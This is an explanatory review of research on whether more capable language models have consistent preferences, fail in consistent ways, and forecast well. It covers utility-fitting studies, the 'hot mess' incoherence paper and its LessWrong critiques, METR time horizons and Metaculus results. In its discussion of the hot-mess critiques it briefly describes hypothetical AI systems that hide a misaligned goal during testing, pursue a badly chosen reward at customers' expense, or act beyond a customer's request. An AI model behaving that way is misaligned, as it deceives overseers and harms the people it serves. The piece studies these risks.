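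In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) put together 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two at a time, asked which it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times and in both orders, because the order of the options can affect a model's answer. For each pair, they then calculated the percentage of times the model picked one option over the other, such as the parrot over the property rights.

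They then looked for scores that would explain these percentages. If each outcome had one fixed score, a model would always pick the higher one, but real models waver. The researchers therefore assumed that the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with a spread σ, which gives:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its average. Suppose the parrot has an average of 1 and a spread of 0.6, and the property rights have an average of 0 and a spread of 0.8. The square root is then 1, so the model should pick the parrot Φ(1) = 84% of the time. A computer adjusts all the averages and spreads until the predicted percentages match the observed ones as closely as possible.

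The last step is to predict the model's choices on pairs that were not used in the fitting. Without this step, the exercise would prove little, because any behavior maximizes some utility function if we choose the function afterwards. Here the researchers fixed the list of outcomes in advance, and 1,000 numbers (500 averages and 500 spreads) have to account for choices across 124,750 possible pairs. If a model's choices had no common ranking behind them, the scores would predict new pairs no better than chance.

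### Better fits in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, and compared the results with each model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. More capable models answered more decisively and had fewer circular preferences, and their preference scores better predicted held-out choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences. Random choices would do so 25% of the time, because the three pairwise choices can turn out in eight ways, two of which are circular.

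The trend extended to gambles, which GARP does not test. The researchers compared a model's score for a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the average of its scores for the two results. The two are equal for an expected-utility maximizer, and the gap between them shrank as capability rose. The researchers also asked the models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their own highest score more than 60% of the time.

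On one measure, however, the more capable models looked less like ideal maximizers. Their choices between $1,000 now and a different sum later fitted a *hyperbolic* discount curve better than smaller models' choices did. Suppose, for example, that a hyperbolic discounter divides every payment by 1 + 0.1 × the number of months until it arrives. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,080 in a month, which it values at $982. But it prefers $1,080 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12 months, because it values the first at $470 and the second at $455. If it applies the same rule a year later, it will change its mind and take the $1,000. People discount in much the same way, and economists usually treat the resulting reversals as inconsistent.

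The resemblance to people suggests a less alarming explanation for the trend. More capable models may simply know better which outcomes people consider good, and answer accordingly. Mazeika and colleagues found that different models' scores became more alike as capability rose, and they suspect the cause is overlapping training data. But few people would defend some of the rankings. For example, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life, although it might deny any such preference if asked outright.

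The good fit has held up in newer models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models and four kinds of outcome, such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. The fitted scores predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and never less than 88.9%. Qwen3.5 9B, a fairly small model, did about as well as the others, at 93.6%. Apparently a model no longer has to be especially large to rank a fixed list consistently.

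### A ladder that exposes a contradiction

A consistent ranking of a fixed list doesn't guarantee sensible choices about anything else. A model that always picked the outcome with the shorter description would never have circular preferences, but rewording the descriptions could change its choices. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, therefore tested whether preferences carry over to new cases. They reasoned that anyone who prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

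They took outcomes from Mazeika's list and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, with the original in the middle, three worse versions below it and three better ones above. They then compared every step with the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. Here is an invented ladder, in which a model chooses between a cleaner river and a new public library:

| Step | The river is clean enough for ... | Times the model picks the river, out of 20 |
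|---|---|---|
| 1 | no fish at all | 0 |
| 2 | a few hardy fish | 2 |
| 3 | most fish | 6 |
| 4 (original) | people to wade in | 14 |
| 5 | people to swim in | 7 |
| 6 | people to drink from, after filtering | 16 |
| 7 | people to drink from untreated | 19 |

The model usually picks a river fit for wading over the library, but usually picks the library over a river fit for swimming. Suppose that when someone offers it the two rivers, it always picks the one fit for swimming. Its preferences then run in a circle, like those of the adviser with the bonds:

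U(swimming) > U(wading) > U(library) > U(swimming)

If the list had contained only the wading river and the library, the researchers would have found nothing wrong.

Each test paired a ladder with a comparison outcome, and a model passed if it never picked a higher step less often than a lower one. With 100 ladders and 30 comparison outcomes, each model faced 3,000 tests. Ajayi and colleagues tried 16 configurations, counting a model with reasoning on separately from the same model with it off. With reasoning on, a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. The average pass rate was 59.5%, and the highest was 80.1%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on.

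When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they correctly chose the higher step as the better one 97.3% of the time on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with reasoning on did so 99.4% of the time, yet it passed only 58.6% of the tests against other outcomes.

The pass rate exaggerates the inconsistency, though. A drop from 14 picks to 13 fails the test just as a drop from 14 to 7 does, but only a drop that crosses the halfway mark can produce a circle. The models generally responded to the improvements. On average, a curve that only rose or only fell explained 93% of the variation in how often they picked each step. For 95% of the ladders, knowing the step also helped predict choices the researchers had held out. As with Yu's patients, at least some of the inconsistency may be wavering around a consistent ranking.

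Some of the ladders may also be faulty. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them, people revised 35, and GPT-5.5 checked 146 before the researchers settled on 100. One check was whether each step changed only the intended property. It was inconclusive for 115 of the 146, and the researchers kept those ladders unless they failed another check. But a faulty ladder can't easily explain why a model would rate step 5 as better than step 4, then value step 5 less than step 4 when each is compared with a library.

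In another respect, the test is too easy. A model that picks the library 20 times out of 20 at every step passes, because its choices never move in the wrong direction. That may even be the right choice if the model values libraries more than any river. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its choices changed unusually little from step to step. With reasoning on, only 58% of its tests showed a statistically reliable rise, the lowest figure for any configuration. Its high pass rate may therefore reflect how firm its answers were more than how well it weighed the improvements.

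### Size, reasoning and training

Ajayi and colleagues found no clear benefit from size. They tested three sizes of GPT-5.4, with these pass rates:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Mini beat the largest model both with and without reasoning. Nano with reasoning beat the largest model without it. Llama 3.1 8B, a much less capable model from Meta, passed 60.0% of its tests without reasoning, slightly more than the largest GPT-5.4 model passed with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, might make the small model more consistent, but they did not test this.

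They conclude that reasoning matters more than size, which is true of the GPT-5.4 models but less clear for others. Reasoning raised the pass rate by only 4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, and lowered it from 79.5% to 70.7% for GLM-4.5, a Chinese model. Even in the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning made a reliable rise up the ladder less common, so part of the gain may come from firmer answers.

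Pessimists could reply that reasoning is itself a way of becoming more capable, since models generally solve hard problems better with reasoning on. That seems fair, and it would mean that the GPT-5.4 results support a link between capability and coherence, while GLM-4.5 is an exception. The ladders count against the idea that making models bigger is enough.

Results from GLM-4.5 also suggest that post-training makes a large difference. The version trained only to predict text passed 10.1% of the tests, and its choices often moved in the wrong direction as the outcomes improved. The finished version passed 79.5% without reasoning. The researchers had to question the two versions differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is far larger than any they found between models of different sizes.

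Consistency also varied by subject. With reasoning on, models passed 89% of tests about life and species but 39% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues think the models may be reproducing disagreements in human writing, which would make sense if a model learned from many people whose views were each consistent but differed from one another. But only four ladders were about life and species and three about personal freedom, so a few badly written ones could account for much of the difference.

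### When an irrelevant option changes the odds

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) used simpler choices whose features they could control exactly. They offered 12 models pairs of investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, which here measures risk. The models had to answer immediately with a single letter. For the open models, the researchers could read the probability of each letter from the model's internal scores. For the others, they mostly had to estimate it by asking repeatedly.

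The models' choices satisfied most of the axioms. They always favored a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and their preferences changed smoothly as the numbers changed. Circular preferences were rare. When a model preferred A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C at least 95% of the time, except for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which did so 86% of the time.

But most models did not choose equally between two identical portfolios. Several picked the portfolio labelled with the same letter nearly every time, while a consistent chooser would pick each half the time. This does no harm when the portfolios are identical, and the researchers removed its effect from most of their other tests by swapping the letters.

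The models also violated a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. (This is different from the independence axiom, which concerns gambles.) Under this condition, adding a third portfolio that is worse than the other two should not change the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. Unlike the guest choosing cake, who had a reason to respond to a new slice, an investor has no reason to think differently about two good portfolios when a bad one is added.

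Buchanan and Foster scored this condition as follows:

Score = 2 / (1 + factor by which the odds change)

Suppose a model picks A over B 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. After a worse portfolio C appears, it picks A 82% of the time when it picks either A or B, or odds of about 4.5 to 1. The odds have tripled, so the score is 2 / (1 + 3) = 0.5. A perfect score is 1. The models' average scores ranged from 0.12 for Google's Gemma 4 to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B.

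This is a milder fault than a circular preference, because the model in the example still prefers A. An irrelevant option is likely to reverse a preference only when the first two options are nearly equal.

In all three families with two sizes, the larger model scored worse:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.30 |

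Part of this comes from the formula, because the same proportional disturbance changes a model's odds by a larger factor when its preferences are stronger. The larger Qwen and Llama models responded more strongly to differences between portfolios than the smaller ones. But GPT-4o did not respond more strongly than GPT-4o mini, so the formula can't easily explain GPT-4o's lower score. Three pairs of fairly old models can't establish that size makes the problem worse, but there is no sign in these results that it helps.

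Training did help. Buchanan and Foster trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B to choose as if it were almost indifferent to risk, and another to choose more cautiously. On new pairs of portfolios, each copy showed almost exactly the intended attitude, and both treated identical portfolios nearly equally. The researchers had made a small model more consistent in this respect without making it bigger, and they could choose which preference it showed. The training covered only portfolios, so it doesn't show that a developer could do the same for every decision a model might be asked to make.

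### Will a model work for what it prefers?

Pessimists worry about what a system will do, and a ranking is dangerous only if it affects behavior. To test this, Zhou and Ackerman told each of their seven models that its writing would enter a competition, and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the piece won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. The tasks were essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Three language models then judged which of the two pieces was better, without knowing what either prompt had offered.

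The writing with the preferred outcome at stake won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit on its own. Offering outcomes further apart in the ranking didn't help, nor did letting the models reason before writing essays.

By itself, this would not show that the models were indifferent to the outcomes. Many of the low-ranked outcomes still involved saving lives. Suppose extra effort raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and a model values the two outcomes at 100 and 20. Extra effort would then add 10 points of expected utility in one case and 2 in the other. If effort has no downside, a model that maximizes expected utility would do its best both times, and the judges would see no difference.

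Another of their experiments makes this explanation unlikely. Both versions of the prompt offered funding for treatment at a children's hospital, but one also urged the model to do its best. Writing from that version won 76.8% of the time, with a clear benefit in 25 of the 28 combinations. A model already trying its hardest to win the money would have had little room to improve. In another comparison, models wrote no better when the prize was saving 1,000 people than when there was no prize.

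The models may not have treated the sponsor's promise as real. People don't work harder for a prize they think is imaginary, even if they would love to have it. But when winning would fund something harmful, the models' writing got worse. It won only 40.5% of the time against writing with no prize at stake, even after the researchers removed refusals. The researchers had chosen harmful causes that companies had probably trained the models to avoid, so training may have given the models a reluctance that affects their work. Their ranking of good outcomes seems to have had no such effect.

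Preferences may influence what a model recommends more than how well it performs tasks. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. This fits the museum question, where the largest models usually named the painting they had scored highest.

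In some jobs, a model can influence outcomes just by making recommendations. If a fund lets a model pick its investments, the model's attitude to risk affects how the money is invested, whether or not the model would write a better essay to get what it prefers. But the robot that steals resources to play more chess has to keep working towards the outcome it ranks highest without being asked. Zhou and Ackerman found no sign that the models they tested would make even a modest extra effort to get what they prefer, although they left out the latest frontier models because of the cost.

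## Do more capable AI models fail in more consistent ways?

Zhou and Ackerman looked for signs of a model's goals in the quality of its work, but its mistakes could also provide evidence. A model pursuing the wrong goal should repeatedly err in the same direction, while a confused model's errors should show no consistent direction.

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein predicted that the failures of advanced AI would mostly look like confusion. According to his "hot mess" theory, the more intelligent something is, the less its behavior fits any single goal. For example, people are apparently the most intelligent animals, yet they keep changing their aims and undermining their own plans. He also thought language models misbehaved for trivial reasons, such as the exact wording of a prompt, and almost never because they were pursuing a rival goal.

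### Ranking ants, companies and chatbots

Sohl-Dickstein tested the theory with a small survey, which *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports again alongside its own experiments. Four people listed 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five people then sorted the entries by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organizations and AI models alike, the entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

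The judges of intelligence largely agreed, but the judges of coherence disagreed widely. The wording of the question may partly explain this, because it described coherence in three ways: how well one fixed utility function explains the entity's behavior, how well its behavior fits a consistent set of goals, and how far it avoids being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". An entity can fit one of these descriptions but not another. For example, a doctor who also paints, sails and sits on the town council isn't maximizing any one thing, but she isn't undermining herself either.

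Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and suggested another problem with it. A crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone, but we understand less of what a crow does, so it may strike us as more erratic. The lists of organizations could also have created the pattern. People tend to think of successful organizations, and a company can succeed by being clever or by being well organized. If few companies that are neither succeed, the two traits will seem to trade off among successful companies even if they are unrelated among companies in general.

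### Two ways of being wrong

Opinions about models can't tell us how models actually fail. Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, therefore measured it, using a standard formula from statistics:

Error = bias² + variance

Suppose a fund is worth $10 a share, and an adviser values it on three occasions at $12, $13 and $14. His average is $13, so his bias is 3 and his bias² is 9. Variance is the average squared distance of his valuations from their own average, which is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67. Bias² and variance add up to his total error of about 9.67, which is the average squared distance of his valuations from the true value. A second adviser values the fund at $7, $10 and $13. Her average is $10, so she has no bias, and her total error of 6 is all variance.

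Hägele and colleagues then calculated the share of error that comes from variance:

Error-incoherence = variance / error

The first adviser has an error-incoherence of 7% and the second has one of 100%.

Because this is a share, it can rise while a model improves in every respect, as in this invented comparison:

| | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
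| Larger model | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 75% |

The larger model has a fifth of the smaller one's error, and its answers vary less between attempts. But its bias has fallen much faster than its variance, so most of its remaining error comes from inconsistency.

Hägele and colleagues had models fix bugs in real software and checked each fix with a set of automatic tests. If a model's fix passes a given test with probability p, the bias² for that test is (1 − p)², the variance is p(1 − p) and the error is 1 − p, so the error-incoherence is p. Across all the tests for one bug, error-incoherence is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a pass if the model started again from scratch.

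Two models with the same average score can therefore differ a good deal in error-incoherence. Suppose a repair has two tests. One model passes the first test 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, while another passes each 50% of the time. Both pass half their tests on average, but the first model's error-incoherence is 18% and the second's is 50%. The first model usually fails the second test, and trying again rarely helps.

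### Longer reasoning, more scattered errors

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the Qwen3 family of open models. These were current in the summer of 2025 but are now well behind the best. The researchers gave the models graduate-level science questions, the broad exam MMLU, the software repairs, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would feel about humans disconnecting it. Each model attempted each problem at least 30 times.

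Hägele and colleagues grouped the problems by how long a model reasoned about them on average, and found that error-incoherence rose with reasoning length for every model. In the software repair tasks, it rose with the number of actions a model took. When asked one question about disconnection repeatedly, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt, though the researchers picked that example because it was among the most variable.

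Models reason longer about harder problems, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To control for this, the researchers split a model's attempts at the same problem into a longer half and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, offers another explanation. A short chain of plausible reasoning may lead to only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one could lead to any of them. The pattern would then come from the questions and could appear no matter who answered them.

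Another result in the paper suggests that reasoning length isn't the cause. When Hägele and colleagues used the companies' own settings to give models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly, except in Sonnet 4. If long reasoning scattered the answers, a larger budget should have increased incoherence. An unusually long attempt may instead indicate that the model is struggling.

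Whatever the cause, the pattern differs from what we might expect of a system with a steady pull towards the wrong goal. Imagine an agent that moves along a line. Each step misses by 0.1 in the same direction, and also by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The consistent misses add up in full, while the random ones partly cancel out:

| Steps | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
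| 10 | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9% |

At first the noise hides the pull, but by the end the pull accounts for nearly all of the error. Hägele and colleagues found that errors instead became less alike as tasks got longer. The comparison is loose, because answers to exam questions can't drift without limit as this agent can. But it suggests that the models' failures on these tasks did not come mainly from a small, persistent aim of their own.

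Averaging several attempts reduces the scatter. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. For the larger model in the invented comparison, averaging six attempts would cut the variance from 0.06 to 0.01 and the error-incoherence from 75% to 33%. This works for exam answers, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a customer's database.

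### Does size make errors more consistent?

The link between error-incoherence and model size is much less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Error-incoherence fell with model size on the easiest questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend there was noisy. Bias shrank with size at a similar rate in every group, but variance shrank much more slowly on the hard questions.

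The fall on easy questions might partly reflect errors in the exam's answer key, which the calculation assumes is always right. When the key is wrong, a model that gives the correct answer every time will seem to make a perfectly consistent mistake. Such cases could make up much of the error that remains once a model has learned the easy material.

On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence also tended to rise with model size in Google's Gemma 3, but not in Meta's Llama 3. For Qwen3, how long a model reasoned about a group of questions predicted its error-incoherence better than the model's size did.

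Variance's share of the error rose most clearly with model size in an artificial task. The researchers wrote a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical bowl by taking small steps downhill, and trained models to imitate it. The bowl was much steeper in some directions than in others, which made the program's path hard to follow. These models were tiny, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters (the numbers a model learns), compared with 32 billion in the largest Qwen3 model in the study. Larger models finished closer to the bottom, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

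Pessimists often fear the opposite order, in which a system becomes good at pursuing goals before it has the right one. But the experiment gave the models only one objective to learn, and every training example demonstrated it. Real training has to convey what people want through rewards and examples that may fit several goals. The variance also has a different meaning here, since it was measured across 4,096 different starting points. The models always took the step to which they assigned the highest probability, so a second attempt from the same point would have followed the same path.

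### The quarrel over "coherence"

The paper originally claimed more than these results show. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the ICLR conference's website says that models become more incoherent the longer they reason, and predicts that AI will sometimes cause industrial accidents but is less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal, meaning one its developers didn't intend. An accompanying blog post describes a hypothetical AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

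RobertM (2026) soon objected on LessWrong, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be extremely competent but almost perfectly "incoherent", because nearly all of its tiny error is variance. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would be perfectly "coherent".

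David Johnston, commenting below the post, thinks the measure is still relevant to the dispute about AI risk. An AI that is very good at achieving goals but has acquired the wrong one should usually fail in the same way, because it will pursue that goal effectively. Johnston mentions a video game agent that learned to move right when it was supposed to pursue a coin. If powerful systems fail in inconsistent ways instead, that is at least some evidence that they are not competent systems with a wrong goal.

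This seems right about systems that show their goals openly. RobertM is describing an AI that hides its goals and would look friendly but slightly "incoherent" during testing. If such an AI took an exam, it would try to give the right answers, and its only mistakes would be accidental. The researchers would then record low bias, with variance making up a high share of the error, just as they would for a harmless model that made the same mistakes. Scattered errors on exam questions are therefore weak evidence about what a system would do if it saw a chance to misbehave without being caught.

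RobertM also calls it selective emphasis to write in the abstract that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". By his count, error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most experiments. For Gemma 3, it fell in four of the five groups of MMLU questions and rose only slightly in the hardest. RobertM first wrote that coherence increased with size in *almost every* experiment, but he softened this after Johnston challenged it. The experiments probably show no consistent effect of size.

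He also objects to extrapolating from small models to superintelligence. When a tiny model fails to reach the bottom of the bowl, it fails because it lacks the ability, not because it has a different goal. A decline in that kind of bias is therefore poor evidence about whether a much more capable system will have the right goals. One of the researchers replied that trends in toy systems have often continued in large ones, and that he trusts measurements more than thought experiments. But a trend has to be reasonably clear before anyone can extend it, and as models get larger, the results rise, fall or stay level depending on the test.

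The paper also has a theoretical argument for expecting incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, which means that each state leads to the next by fixed rules, possibly with some randomness. Hägele and colleagues point out that only a vanishingly small fraction of dynamical systems optimize one fixed quantity. RobertM replies with a point from Claude Opus 4.5, that systems able to write grammatical English are just as rare. Companies produce them anyway because training doesn't pick systems at random. Hägele and colleagues' argument shows that a coherent optimizer won't appear by accident, but companies are working hard to build AI that can complete long and difficult projects.

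### What the researchers took back

One of the researchers replied to RobertM in the discussion and agreed with part of his criticism. The researcher wrote that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The study had not measured how many errors a model makes, or whether its errors *within* one attempt are related. The researcher also accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for AI safety, especially for superintelligence.

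The difference between errors within an attempt and errors across attempts matters for long tasks. An AI that runs a company for a year might happen to decide early on that market share is all that matters, and then pursue it single-mindedly until December. If a second copy settled on profit and a third on prestige, their errors would count as incoherent under this measure, even though each copy pursued its own goal consistently.

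Hägele and colleagues revised both their blog post and their paper. In the updated post, they use the term "error incoherence", call its relationship with intelligence "inconsistent", and describe the results as only "a piece of evidence" about future failures. They name the link with longer reasoning and action as the most robust finding. In the paper's abstract, they changed the conference version's claim that models become more incoherent to say that models' *failures* do, but they kept the prediction about industrial accidents.

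*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that even the narrower term is too broad, because the figure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

Hägele and colleagues always made one large exception to their reassurance. They divide bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what people wanted. Better learning can close only the first gap. If a company rewards a sales assistant for every signature, a more capable assistant will get more signatures, including some from customers who don't understand the contract.

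In the invented comparison, suppose the larger model's remaining bias² of 0.02 comes entirely from a badly chosen reward. If the next model cuts the variance from 0.06 to 0.005, its error-incoherence will fall from 75% to 20%. A rising share of scattered errors could therefore reverse later, when most of the remaining errors come from the reward. The researchers chose tasks, such as exam questions with a known answer, where they saw no meaningful gap between what was rewarded and what developers wanted, so we can't infer from their results how common such gaps are elsewhere.

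### But models can work for longer

Some critics found it implausible that AI is becoming less coherent, because models now complete much longer tasks than they used to. One commenter on RobertM's post asks how anyone could think this while companies compete on a benchmark from METR, a research organization that measures how long a task AI systems can handle.

METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so the model may finish much sooner. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put it at at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

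The recent figures are rough. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) corrected the values for recent models downward by up to 20%. METR also regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so the Mythos figure is only a lower limit. In a June 2026 post about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR did not consider its newest estimates robust.

Even so, the increase is far too large for these problems to account for it. A model can't finish a day's work if it loses track of the project's purpose partway through. Longer horizons show that models have become better at directing many steps toward one goal, at least when someone else has set it.

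But a time horizon doesn't show whether a model makes the same mistake or different ones in the half of its attempts that fail. Error-incoherence measures this regardless of how often the model fails, so time horizons and error-incoherence can rise together. Hägele and colleagues found the increase in error-incoherence when they compared long tasks with short ones. If people give better models longer tasks, the failures they see may become less consistent even if errors on any particular task do not.

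A 50% horizon is also a low standard for plans that a single mistake can ruin. Suppose a model with a 16-hour horizon is equally likely to ruin the task in each hour of work. Its chance of doing so would be about 4.2% per hour (0.958^16 ≈ 0.5), and it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. METR's figures don't show that failures are spread this evenly, though.

### Relative and absolute coherence

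Another commenter on RobertM's post proposes two terms that clarify the disagreement. *Absolute coherence* is the ability to make many things work together. *Relative coherence* is how well something's parts work together compared with how well they could after small rearrangements. The commenter thinks Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it is far more capable. In these terms, its relative coherence has fallen while its absolute coherence has presumably grown.

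Sohl-Dickstein had allowed for this in 2023. He suggested that what an entity can achieve is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. To use invented numbers, a start-up of 10 people that directs 80% of its effort at a common purpose does the work of 8 people. A corporation of 10,000 that manages only 30%, with the rest going into rival projects and office politics, still does the work of 3,000. Survey respondents would rate the corporation as more of a hot mess, but it would still be the greater threat to a competitor.

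A person's knowledge can also become less well integrated as they learn to do more. The commenter describes learning some theorems from a textbook well enough to solve the exercises, but without seeing how they relate to the rest of mathematics. Something similar might happen to a language model that learns a new skill without connecting it to its other skills, although no one has measured relative coherence in models directly.

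METR's horizons are closest to a measure of absolute coherence, and the survey was mostly about relative coherence. Error-incoherence describes only a model's failures, not how well it organizes its successes, so it measures neither. The fitted utilities that predicted models' choices so well show something else, that a model's preferences fit one ranking, usually when it answers a short question with a single letter. Hägele and colleagues found the most scattered errors in the opposite conditions, when models reason at length or take many actions.

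These measures can therefore all rise together. Suppose an old version of an AI travel agent has circular preferences among trains, planes and buses. It can plan a weekend but not a month, and it nearly always exceeds the budget. A new version ranks every kind of transport consistently and plans most month-long trips without a fault. When it does fail, it might book a hotel for the wrong year, forget a visa or send the luggage to the wrong city. Its preferences are more coherent and it can handle longer plans, but its mistakes have less in common.

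The new version ranks its options consistently when asked and works well towards goals that customers give it, but it could do both without being a maximizer, which would have one overriding aim of its own. The commenter who proposed the two terms doubts that even people have such an aim. We take up new projects because they interest us, and we rarely check that they serve the same purpose as the old ones.

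A capable system might also stay somewhat inconsistent because, as Bales pointed out, consistency takes effort. Someone else in the discussion adds that an agent already much more powerful than its opponents may do better to act at once and accept the waste its inconsistency causes. Such an AI could be dangerous without being fully coherent. But the more open-ended an agent's goals are, the more it gains from becoming consistent first, because it has more time to benefit.

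Sohl-Dickstein suggested that researchers watch for the point where intelligence and coherence begin to rise together, and treat it as a warning. In experiments like those of Hägele and colleagues, that warning would be errors that become more alike as tasks get longer, as they do for the agent that misses by 0.1 in the same direction at every step.

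## Do more capable AI models show better judgment?

An AI travel agent that plans a month-long trip without a mistake may still book it when the customer only asked what it would cost. Avoiding that takes judgment about what the customer wants and where the task ends. No single test measures such judgment, but researchers have compared how well different models predict uncertain events and reason in writing about moral problems. Developers and outside evaluators have also recorded, less systematically, how models behave when they act on someone's behalf.

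### Predicting uncertain events

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has run tournaments between AI systems, or "bots", and professional forecasters since 2024. The questions are about future events, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, so no model can have learned the answers in training. Metaculus combines the forecasts of the best bots, does the same for the professionals, and compares the two teams. On a yes-or-no question, the bots score:

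100 × ln(bots' probability of what happened / professionals' probability of what happened)

For instance, if a bill passes after the bots gave it a 65% chance and the professionals 80%, the bots score about −21. An average of zero would mean that the teams did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages so far:

| Tournament | Bots' average score | Clear win for the professionals? |
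|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The first four scores are so uncertain that the bots may not have changed at all over that period, but luck is unlikely to explain the jump that followed. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* gives non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals of −28.6 to −11.4 for the second quarter of 2025 and −4.9 to 2.4 for spring 2026. The best individual professionals still beat every bot, but their number fell from nine of the ten in the spring to four in the summer.

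On September 5, 2026, a bot won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other bots came second and fifth in the seasonal forecasting contest, which has hundreds of entrants. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, in Hindustan Times, points out that the people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and that the contest doesn't test predictions more than about four months ahead.

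ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, includes older models. It measures accuracy using Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty, and lower scores are better. In autumn 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 0.131 and GPT-4.5, released in 2025, scored 0.101. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081. By July 2026, several AI systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from theirs, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

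Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main objection is fair. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, and the institute has to extrapolate from those predictions to the different questions that AI systems answer now. The institute acknowledges this problem and has planned a new round. Metaculus avoids the problem by giving both teams the same questions in the same season, and it also finds that they perform nearly equally well.

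Good Judgment also complains that some models could copy market prices. ForecastBench showed them the current prediction-market price, and GPT-4.5 gave exactly that price on 26 of 122 questions, which makes its score a poor measure of its own forecasting. But models that saw no prices also improved on questions of this type, by about 0.036 points a year, so copying can't account for all of the progress.

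### Is better forecasting better judgment?

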